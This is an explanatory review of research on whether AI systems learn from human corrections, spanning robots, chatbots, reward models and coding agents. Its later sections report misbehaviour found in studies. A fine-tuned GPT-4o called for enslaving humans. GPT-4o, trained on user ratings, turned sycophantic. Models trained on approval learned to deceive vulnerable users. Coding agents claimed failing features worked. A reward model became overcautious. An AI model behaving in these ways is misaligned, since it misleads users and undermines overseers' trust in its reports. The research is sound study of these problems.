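Daee and colleagues measured the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews of kitchen products. It was 1.835 without feedback and 1.744 when the software used participants' answers as given. Adjusting for the software's influence on those answers lowered the error to 1.705, and the adjustment helped for all 22 participants. When participants weren't shown the software's estimates, the error was 1.749, so showing the estimates and adjusting for their effect worked better than hiding them.

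The calculation assumes that people combine the estimate with their own knowledge perfectly rationally, which Daee and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It should adjust less, for instance, for someone who barely glances at the estimate than for someone who relies on it.

People's feedback did carry over to new reviews in this study, even without the adjustment, possibly because the software weighed each answer against its data. The movie-review classifier, by contrast, dropped a word as soon as a participant called it irrelevant.

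Feedback may also work better if people can see the reasons for a prediction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposed software that explains how it reached each prediction and lets the user correct the explanation, for example by adding a word, removing one or changing how much it counts. This approach raised participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system.

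According to Wu and colleagues, F1 generally rose as participants in that study gave more feedback. But they also note that the tool had no separate development set, so users can overfit to the test data without knowing it. Daee and colleagues' experiment is therefore clearer evidence that feedback can improve results on new cases.

### Replaying a correction

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Kwon and colleagues tested a simple way to correct such a robot. After a failed attempt, a person watches the video and writes a correction such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds the resulting small movement whenever the robot repeats the task.

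The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how well other people's corrections would work. In simulation, retrying with a correction fixed 65 of 139 failures on tasks the robot had trained on, and 33 of 328 failures on instructions outside its training.

The second figure is low mainly because most of those failures had nothing to do with the size of a movement. One annotator sorted the failing instructions for two robot models into four groups:

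| What went wrong | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot misunderstood the instruction | 47–50% | It takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row |
| It chose the wrong object | 22–25% | It picks up a can when the instruction asks for milk |
| It moved by the wrong amount | 22–23% | Its grasp is a few centimetres too shallow |
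| It didn't finish the plan | 5–7% | It completes the first step and abandons the second |

Adjusting a movement can fix only the third kind of failure. In the others, the method can't represent what the teacher means, a problem called hypothesis-space misspecification. Even within the third group, the researchers wrote corrections for only four of the 13 instructions outside the robot's training.

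The robot also retains nothing it could use elsewhere. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, and the software stores a movement and its timing but not the reason for the movement. A person has to give the robot a new sentence for each new task or change of workspace.

Replaying a correction works best if the robot fails in the same way every time. One correction fixed nine of ten failures at putting a bowl in a drawer. But when Kwon and colleagues replayed another correction in all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures and turned eight of the 41 successes into failures, because the software had no way to detect which attempts the correction would help.

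The simulation totals leave out this kind of harm, because the researchers replayed corrections only after failures. They also didn't compare the corrections with simply trying again, so some of the recoveries may have been luck.

The researchers moved a real robot's base and then tested whether the robot could still pick up and place objects. Corrections raised its successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with the same object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. The researchers wrote a separate correction for each failing run of ten attempts, so the results show that a correction can work repeatedly in nearly the same situation, but not that a correction for one object works for another. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without corrections.

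### Learning when a correction applies

To avoid spoiling successful attempts, a robot needs to know when to use a correction. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, describe a system that tries to work this out from a few interventions:

1. A person takes control of the robot, shows a better movement and describes the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". They also say what type of correction it is.
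2. A model that processes images and text finds the relevant objects and writes a short program. The program contains a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for the behaviour to avoid.
3. The software tests the program on the recording. The penalty should be higher just before the person stepped in than during the correction. If it isn't, the model revises the program.
4. In later attempts, whenever the condition holds and the penalty is high enough, the software predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

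This separates the lesson from the specific movement used to teach it. If a mug hits a coffee machine, the person's exact corrected path around the machine is useful only from that starting position, but the rule "keep the mug clear of the machine" also applies when either object has moved. The person still does part of the generalizing by deciding which corrections belong to the same type.

Bahety and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the robot's model on the same corrections. They used three simulated tasks, with a coffee mug, a blender lid and a kettle, and five to eight corrections each. Fine-tuning raised success by 40% when the robot started from the exact position used during the correction, but the improvement didn't carry over when the researchers moved the objects or used unseen scenes. OopsieRecover did well from the same starting position, and was the best of five methods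 by a statistically clear margin in both other tests.

Fine-tuning usually needs more than eight examples, so the researchers also varied the number of corrections for the mug task. They gave the corrections in randomly chosen arrangements and tested the robot on 25 other arrangements. OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of the test arrangements with eight corrections, while fine-tuning succeeded in 28% with at least eight.

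The advantage was less consistent on a real robot. With three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of the stages across three tasks, against 35.1% for the next-best method. It was clearly better than the uncorrected robot from the same start and in unseen scenes, but the difference was not statistically clear when only the objects had moved.

In another test, the system learned from a single correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided a collision every time. The correction was relevant in all ten, so the test couldn't show whether the robot would overgeneralize, for example by avoiding a handle it needed to grasp.

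The paper doesn't state how many people gave corrections or who they were. The results show what a robot can learn from suitable interventions, but not whether a typical user would step in at the right moment and describe the problem well.

### Turning corrections into general rules

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether corrections can help with tasks that nobody has corrected. The system, MEMO, uses a language model to write code that moves a robot arm. Twenty people from the Virginia Tech community, seven of them with no robotics experience, watched it attempt 20 simulated tasks and gave 224 corrections in their own words.

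MEMO rewrites each correction as a note and looks for a broader lesson. For example, "You hit the table while you were moving" could become a rule to stay at a safe height above the table. MEMO also saves general versions of code that worked. Later, a language model merges notes about similar actions and objects and removes repetition and advice that conflicts with the saved code.

The researchers then tested MEMO on five new simulated tasks without more feedback. It succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 42% when it used the code and unmerged notes, and 40% when it used neither notes nor code. So the corrections helped little on new tasks until the system had merged the notes. When the robot had to pour from a can, for instance, merging raised its success from 40% to 100% because it removed notes unrelated to pouring that kept appearing in the robot's instructions.

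The new tasks resembled the old ones. People had corrected the robot while it opened a bottle, emptied a fridge and put food in a microwave. The test tasks included closing a bottle, emptying a cabinet and putting food in an oven. These tasks are a harder test than moving a mug to another part of the table, but they don't show that the rules would help with an unrelated job.

MEMO also completed 22 of 25 attempts at the same five tasks on a real robot, using notes from the simulation. Without merging, it completed 21. But people could give up to five more corrections during each attempt, so these results reflect both the transferred notes and new help. Merging reduced the average number of corrections needed per attempt from 2.2 to about 1.5.

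MEMO saves a step's code as successful if the user doesn't intervene. If the user overlooks a failure, MEMO can keep the faulty code and later remove correct advice that conflicts with it.

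## Do written corrections to language models carry over to new cases?

Users can correct a language model in their own words, without software first converting the correction into a score or a movement. But those words may not make clear what the model should change. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who told two leading models to "be concise" after both gave long answers. One model shortened its answer, while the other replied that it would keep its responses concise but did not shorten the answer it had already given.

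When a user says an answer is too long, shortening it fixes that answer but doesn't show whether the next one will also be short. It also doesn't show whether the model will still write at length when the user asks for a detailed contract, which the user probably never meant to rule out.

### Does the model fix its answer?

A model that fixes its answer after a correction might also have fixed it if the user had just asked it to try again. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests this by comparing how well a large and a small model improve faulty answers with and without feedback. The table shows how often the models resolved the problem in 2,000 synthetic examples with deliberately introduced faults and in 1,000 examples that were more natural.

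| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, synthetic examples | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, synthetic examples | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural examples | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural examples | 26% | 53% |

The small model gained more percentage points because it failed more often to begin with. But on the natural examples, feedback cut the large model's failures by almost two thirds, from 30% to 11%, and the small model's by about a third, from 74% to 47%.

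*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could fix all their mistakes given good feedback and several chances. Versions of Claude 3.7 and Llama answered questions in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. It could see the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, but was told not to reveal the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

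Accuracy usually rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues estimated how well each model would have done if it had used all the good feedback. Even the best models ended up 15% to 25% below that level on problems from the AIME, a maths competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The gap is smaller on GPQA partly because its questions have four options, so a model could get the right answer by its fourth attempt just by crossing off each rejected option. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and about 86% when told only that its answer was wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. On the AIME, where guessing is much harder, detailed feedback raised Maverick's final accuracy from about 47% to 73%.

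Jiang and colleagues attribute most of Claude 3.7's remaining errors, between 63% and 100% depending on the test, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't incorporate it correctly. The term covers models that are unable to follow the feedback as well as those that ignore it. In one task, models had to multiply ordinary numbers by the rules of base-16 arithmetic, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds.

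The researchers found no sign that models resisted feedback more when they were confident, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Discarding answers the model had already tried improved the results but didn't close the gap.

Klissarov and colleagues found similar limits when they tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on hard maths, programming and reasoning problems. On one maths test, GPT-5 gained more from feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though their first answers were about equally accurate, so skill at solving problems doesn't fully determine how well a model uses feedback. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer after each of two specific hints about a differential equation.

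The models named here all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use feedback better. The test problems were also chosen for their difficulty. Fixing a wrong date or adding a missing paragraph that a user points out is much easier.

### How a critique becomes training data

Correcting a model's answer in one conversation doesn't change how it behaves in the next. A critique can change the model's weights only if a developer turns it into training data.

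Scheurer and colleagues developed an early method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A person criticizes a summary, and a language model writes several revisions. The software picks the revision that best follows the critique and trains the model to produce it from the original text. The critique itself is no longer part of the training example, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from verbal feedback.

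Suppose a doctor objects that a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy to penicillin. The model then trains on a better summary that mentions the allergy, but the training data doesn't include the doctor's reason for the change. The new summary is consistent with "always include allergies", "mention penicillin" and "write longer summaries". Which of these rules the model learns depends on its other training examples and what it learned earlier.

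*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses written critiques directly in training. The method puts each critique before the question and trains the model to produce the answer that received it, so the model learns which answers get which comments. The user or developer can then put a favourable comment before a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would get that comment. On a set of 500 maths problems, the model was right 68.5% of the time when the comment was praise and 17.1% when it described an incoherent answer.

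In a second stage, the model answers questions with praise in the prompt, receives new critiques of those answers and trains on them. Its average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% before any training to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that uses numerical scores. The test problems were new, so the training carried over, at least within maths. On a separate test of following instructions, the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 39.0%.

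GPT-5-nano, a small language model, wrote the critiques. When it imitated the casual comments of ordinary users instead of a professional reviewer's, accuracy was 2.5 points lower but still well above the starting level. This is encouraging for using everyday comments, though the model may have imitated users' tone without their mistakes. For the first stage, the researchers also selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, which required knowing the correct answers.

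When the comments praised answers for being concise, the model's answers became shorter, received more such praise and became shorter still. Each comment may have been fair, but together they unintentionally pushed the model towards answers too short for careful reasoning. This feedback loop made training unstable, and Luo and colleagues got better results by removing comments about length.

### Training a model to use feedback

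Instead of teaching a model one correction at a time, developers can train it to make better use of corrections in general. Two methods published in February 2026 by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind do this with problems whose answers software can check:

1. The model tries to solve a problem.
2. If its answer is wrong, a second model with access to the correct answer or the results of software tests gives it a hint.
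3. The model tries again, using the hint, until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model if it reaches the right answer, which strengthens whatever it did with the hints along the way.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on maths problems only. It then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on another set of difficult maths problems when both received feedback. The table shows some of its results outside maths.

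| Test | Hints from a teacher model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | Yes | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming | Yes | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | Yes | 42.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding a way through a maze | No | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Sorting clues into groups | No | 53.0 | 72.0 |
| Editing code | No | 21.3 | 18.7 |

The average gain across the three tests with a teacher was about seven points, two thirds of it from language puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, which gave the model only one attempt and no hints, barely changed the average. So the improvement probably came from practice with feedback, not just from more maths.

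Klissarov and colleagues ran ten tests without a teacher, including the last three in the table. The trained model beat both the original model and a version trained without hints on seven. Its average gain over the original was nearly five points, but most of that came from three tasks. These results are evidence of a broader skill at working through a task in several steps, but weaker evidence about corrections, because nobody corrected the model during the tests.

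*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method and tests it on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Training the model on maths with hints also made it better at using hints about code, and training it on code made it better at using hints about maths. The model had at most four turns per problem in training, but in the tests it continued to benefit from feedback for up to ten turns.

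Cook and colleagues also tested the model on maths problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. Their training raised accuracy from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had trained only on problems that were complete from the start, so it had learned something about using new information as well as fixing mistakes. When the researchers first trained it on examples of useful questions, it became more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and made fewer premature guesses.

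The teacher in these experiments was a model that had information the learner lacked, and sometimes it was the same model as the learner. A stronger teacher gave more useful hints during tests but made little difference during training. The methods are cheap because developers can turn any problem with a checkable answer into a lesson without hiring anyone to write feedback.

Neither experiment shows how well the models learn from people, who may overlook the real mistake or confidently give a wrong explanation. In training, the hints came from a teacher that could see the answer or the test results, so the model had little chance to learn when to reject advice. Klissarov and colleagues say the same training could encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn of a similar risk for models trained directly on critiques.

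Neither method makes an individual correction permanent. The model has only become better at using the next one.

### Keeping a correction within its scope

When a correction does last, the model can apply it too broadly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RLVF* with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in some situations. The researchers wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the rest. One was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation.

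For each piece of feedback, they used three kinds of prompt:

- In scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which mentions Python but doesn't ask for code.
- Out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 generated the prompts in and near the scope, and the unrelated ones came from an existing collection. The model that was to learn, Mistral-7B, answered them all. For prompts in scope, it then revised its answer to follow the feedback. The method, called C3PO, trained the model on all three groups at once by minimizing a combined loss:

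total loss = L(in scope) + λ₁ L(out of scope) + λ₂ L(near scope)

The first term trains the model towards the revised answers. The other two train it towards its original answers on prompts where the feedback shouldn't apply, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they do so.

For each prompt in scope, the first term compares the revised answer, y⁺, with the original one, y⁻:

L = −log σ(log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

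Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the revised answer twice as likely and the original half as likely, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. This term doesn't limit how training changes the model's answers to other prompts, so the method needs the other two terms.

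The table compares C3PO with three alternatives. The first score, from −1 to 1, measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. The second, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, including on prompts just outside its scope.

| Method | Where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Where it doesn't (lower is better) |
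|---|---|---|
| Putting the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training only on prompts in scope | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best when the feedback applied, but it caused a lot of overgeneralization, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback selectively. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied reduced overgeneralization, but also made the model follow the feedback less when it should have. C3PO was somewhat less effective when the feedback applied, but made far fewer unwanted changes. Stephan and colleagues report that it reduced overgeneralization by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, but the scores in the table show a drop from 0.503 to 0.150, or about 70%.

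The researchers also trained the model separately on two pieces of feedback and added the resulting weight changes. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed each piece almost as well as the model trained on that piece alone. This doesn't show what would happen with dozens of corrections, or with two that conflict.

The test's main weakness is its heavy reliance on GPT-4, which wrote half of the feedback, determined which prompts the feedback should cover, and judged most of the answers. If a user had meant the Python rule to include shell commands, the method could have learned the wrong scope and still scored well. Asking the user whether the rule applies to a few borderline prompts would be a better check.

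Mistral-7B was also small by 2024 standards. Newer models may be better at judging when feedback applies, and the exact scores are a poor guide to how they would behave. The "be concise" example suggests that a leading model could still misjudge when feedback applies, but it is only one conversation.

### Giving instructions or describing the goal

Users can make the scope of a correction easier to infer by explaining what they want to achieve. With "Give me only the code", it's unclear whether the rule applies to a question about choosing a library. "I paste your answers straight into my program" makes clear that the rule is about code the user will run, and implies that the code should be complete.

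Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, used a simulated mushroom hunt to work out when it is better to tell a learner what to pick and when it is better to tell it what features are worth. There were nine kinds of mushroom, each with a value set by its colour and pattern. The learner saw three kinds at a time and had to pick one. A speaker who knew the values could either name a mushroom to pick or give the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2.

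An instruction works very well for the three mushrooms in front of the learner. But a given kind of mushroom appears in only a third of all possible groups of three, so in the other two thirds the learner picks at random. Knowing that blue is bad helps in any group where only some of the mushrooms are blue.

The researchers measured how useful a message is over H choices, of which the speaker can see only the first:

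average value = (1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × expected value later

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points now and 0.4 per choice later, while a description is worth 1.2 now and 1 later. For one choice, the instruction wins by 2 to 1.2. For two, it still wins, by 1.2 to 1.1. For three, the description wins by about 1.07 to 0.93, and its lead grows from there. (These numbers are invented, but the simulations showed the same pattern.)

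As the number of choices increased, the best message also became less relevant to the first choice. In one example, a speaker who cared mainly about the first choice steered the learner towards a spotted red mushroom. A speaker who expected many choices described the value of green, although this made no difference to the first choice. A developer who checks only whether feedback repairs the current answer can therefore mistake a general lesson for poor feedback.

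The descriptions in the simulation were true and precise, and the learner knew exactly how to apply them. Descriptions in conversation don't always have these advantages. A vague goal such as "make it more professional" may help less than an instruction to remove the emojis. A wrong description can also do more damage than a wrong instruction, for the same reason that a correct description helps more than a correct instruction.

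### Facts that depend on a corrected fact

Correcting one fact can mean that others should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested these ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), using about 5,000 edits to facts and questions about what else should change and what should stay the same. For example, one edit made Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, which also makes him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Methods that edited the model's weights often failed to change the related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results.

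One likely reason is that a model can combine a fact in its prompt with its other knowledge when it answers. An edit to the weights may change the answer to one question without affecting the weights behind another. Qin and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*. They compared the weight changes that would make a model more likely to state the original fact with the changes that would make it more likely to state a related one. The more similar the changes were, the more likely an edit was to carry over.

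Two facts can be closely connected in logic but not in the model's weights, so correcting one may not correct the other. Making many edits doesn't solve this problem, because each can have side effects. Reviewing earlier research, Jiang and colleagues report that a handful of edits can work well, but that further edits make models worse at unrelated tasks.

### When narrow training has broad effects

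Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. When the researchers then asked the model a selection of unrelated questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

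In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it didn't become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the original model had learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions as well as about code. In the original examples, "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both explain the assistant's behaviour. When the user asks for insecure code to learn from, "harm the user" no longer explains it.

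The researchers chose these examples to study bad behaviour, not to correct a model. But someone who corrects a model by rewriting its answers also provides training examples, and the model can learn more from them than the person intended. Giving a reason in the prompt can change what the model learns from the same answer, as mentioning the security class did.

The effect was also easy to reverse in at least some cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. But a developer would first have to notice the problem, and testing only the quality of the model's code wouldn't reveal its hostile answers to other questions.

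## What do everyday users' corrections teach deployed AI systems?

People who use chatbots often correct them, usually by rewording a request or complaining about an answer. Companies get these corrections free and in huge numbers. But most users aren't trying to teach the system anything, and nobody has checked whether the corrections are right. It is also hard to tell which messages are corrections.

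### How much feedback chat logs contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a website where visitors compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. More than half of the labeled messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback.

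*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also used WildChat but found much less feedback. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, classed about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

The two studies define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a message as negative feedback if the user rewords the request or asks for something the answer left out. Peng and colleagues told their model to use only "strong and explicit evidence" and to class unclear follow-ups as neutral. If a user rewords a question after a poor answer, the message counts as negative feedback in the first study and probably as neutral in the second.

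This may not explain the whole gap. Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand and found that about 14% of the neutral ones were questions related to the previous answer, while the rest were new requests. Counting such questions as feedback would raise the total only from 18% to about 30%.

Sampling probably matters too. Liu and colleagues labeled whole conversations, so a few long ones could supply many of the messages. Some may be long because the user kept trying to get a better answer. Peng and colleagues sampled from a much larger collection after removing conversations of more than 20 turns and requests of fewer than five words.

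The choice of labeler could also make a difference. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback themselves. Peng and colleagues used a different model and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate, but the model may have missed some feedback.

Neither study shows how often the chatbots were wrong, because users don't complain about errors they overlook.

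### What models learn from complaints

Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answer based on the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the rewritten answer to the user's original request.

The small models could improve for reasons other than the complaints. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the original chatbots, so its answers would probably have been better anyway. The requests that led to complaints might also be unusually useful for training. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing any complaints. Some copies were trained on answers to the same requests, and others on answers to randomly chosen requests.

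The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, no complaint shown | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
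| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 51.7 when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers without seeing users' complaints, but only to 31.8 when it saw them. The improvement therefore came from the stronger model, and the complaints reduced it by about 20 points. On MT-Bench, the complaints raised each model's score by about half a point.

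With LMSYS data, showing the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation, then complains that the answer is too hard for the ten-year-old it was meant for. The training example pairs the original request, which doesn't mention a child, with an explanation written for a child. The complaint was justified, but a model trained on many such examples could start simplifying explanations for adults.

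Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average in both the LMSYS and WildChat data. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to do something it should refuse, and users praised it when it complied. Training a model to repeat praised answers would reinforce this compliance. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so praise can also come from users who asked a demanding question and got a good answer.

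### Filtering the feedback

Peng and colleagues had more success after filtering users' feedback heavily. They used it to train a reward model in these steps:

1. gpt-oss-120b sorts users' replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with unclear replies in the middle.
2. Software relabels an unclear reply as positive if the user said something positive about the same topic within two turns. This adds about 12,300 positive examples. The researchers checked 20 cases and found that the assumption held in 90% of them.
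3. gpt-oss-120b looks for complaints about refusals that were justified, and corrects 572 labels.
4. Software discards the replies that are still unclear, which leaves about 186,000 labeled answers.

The larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models did about as well as conventional ones trained on people's choices between answers. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the highest of ten models. On RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, while the best model scored 95.1%. When they used it to train Llama 3.1 8B further, Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised the average to 60.4.

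Reward models also did better when the same amount of feedback data came from ten times as many users.

Correcting 572 labels to remove users' unjustified complaints changed only 0.3% of the data, but it made the smaller reward model safer on harmful requests and overcautious on harmless ones. In one test, the model preferred a refusal for 90.4% of harmful requests, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. For harmless requests, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%.

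It is also unclear how much of this success is due to the users. When a user's reply was unclear, the labeling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the answer based on its own assessment, so some of the "user feedback" may be the model's judgment of the answer. A fair comparison would be a reward model trained on gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the same answers, made without seeing the users' replies. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of their filtering steps but did not make this comparison.

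### Training a model on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

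Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results suggested that these users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. OpenAI decided to release the model because users had responded well.

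This A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well in the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

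In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. Someone checking average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

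Some users give bad feedback on purpose. In 2022, Ju and colleagues studied conversations with a public chatbot that attracted both helpful users and trolls. The most reliable way to filter out trolls was to look at each person's behaviour across many messages, because a single message often wasn't enough to identify a troll. This requires a record of who said what, which an anonymous collection of ratings may not provide.

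### What developers correct in coding agents

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands for software developers. Their logs contain many more explicit corrections than the chat logs that Peng and colleagues studied. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In sessions with the agent Claude Code, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on about 3%. These users are early adopters with public projects, so the figures may not apply to other developers.

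Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. For example, some users changed their goals partway through a session, and an instruction to start again may be the agent's first indication of the new goal.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what developers objected to. They analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model first found 29,896 apparent problems, but a second check rejected almost half of them, for example because the developer had never expressed dissatisfaction. The remaining 16,118 problems included:

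- breaking an explicit instruction (38%)
- misunderstanding what the developer wanted (27%)
- misreporting the agent's own work, such as claiming that a failing feature worked (23%)
- writing faulty code (18%).

A problem could belong to more than one category. In 44% of the misunderstandings, the developer's request left out something important, so a better request might have made the correction unnecessary.

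The logs rarely show whether a correction worked. Tang and colleagues could confirm a fix in only 9% of cases, mostly after the developer pushed back. The outcome of the rest was unknown, partly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

Problems also tended to recur. After a session with at least one problem, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. This could be because agents forget corrections between sessions, or because some projects are harder than others.

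Logs of pushback omit errors that developers fix without comment or never notice. Tang and colleagues point out that this skews the logs, because a developer may quietly fix a small coding error but complain when the agent ignores an instruction. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed, but they can do this only if they recognize when they need to.

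Other records can fill part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote with the code that users finally saved to their projects, and found that only 59% of the agents' code remained. Users left out much of the rest, often for reasons the logs don't record.

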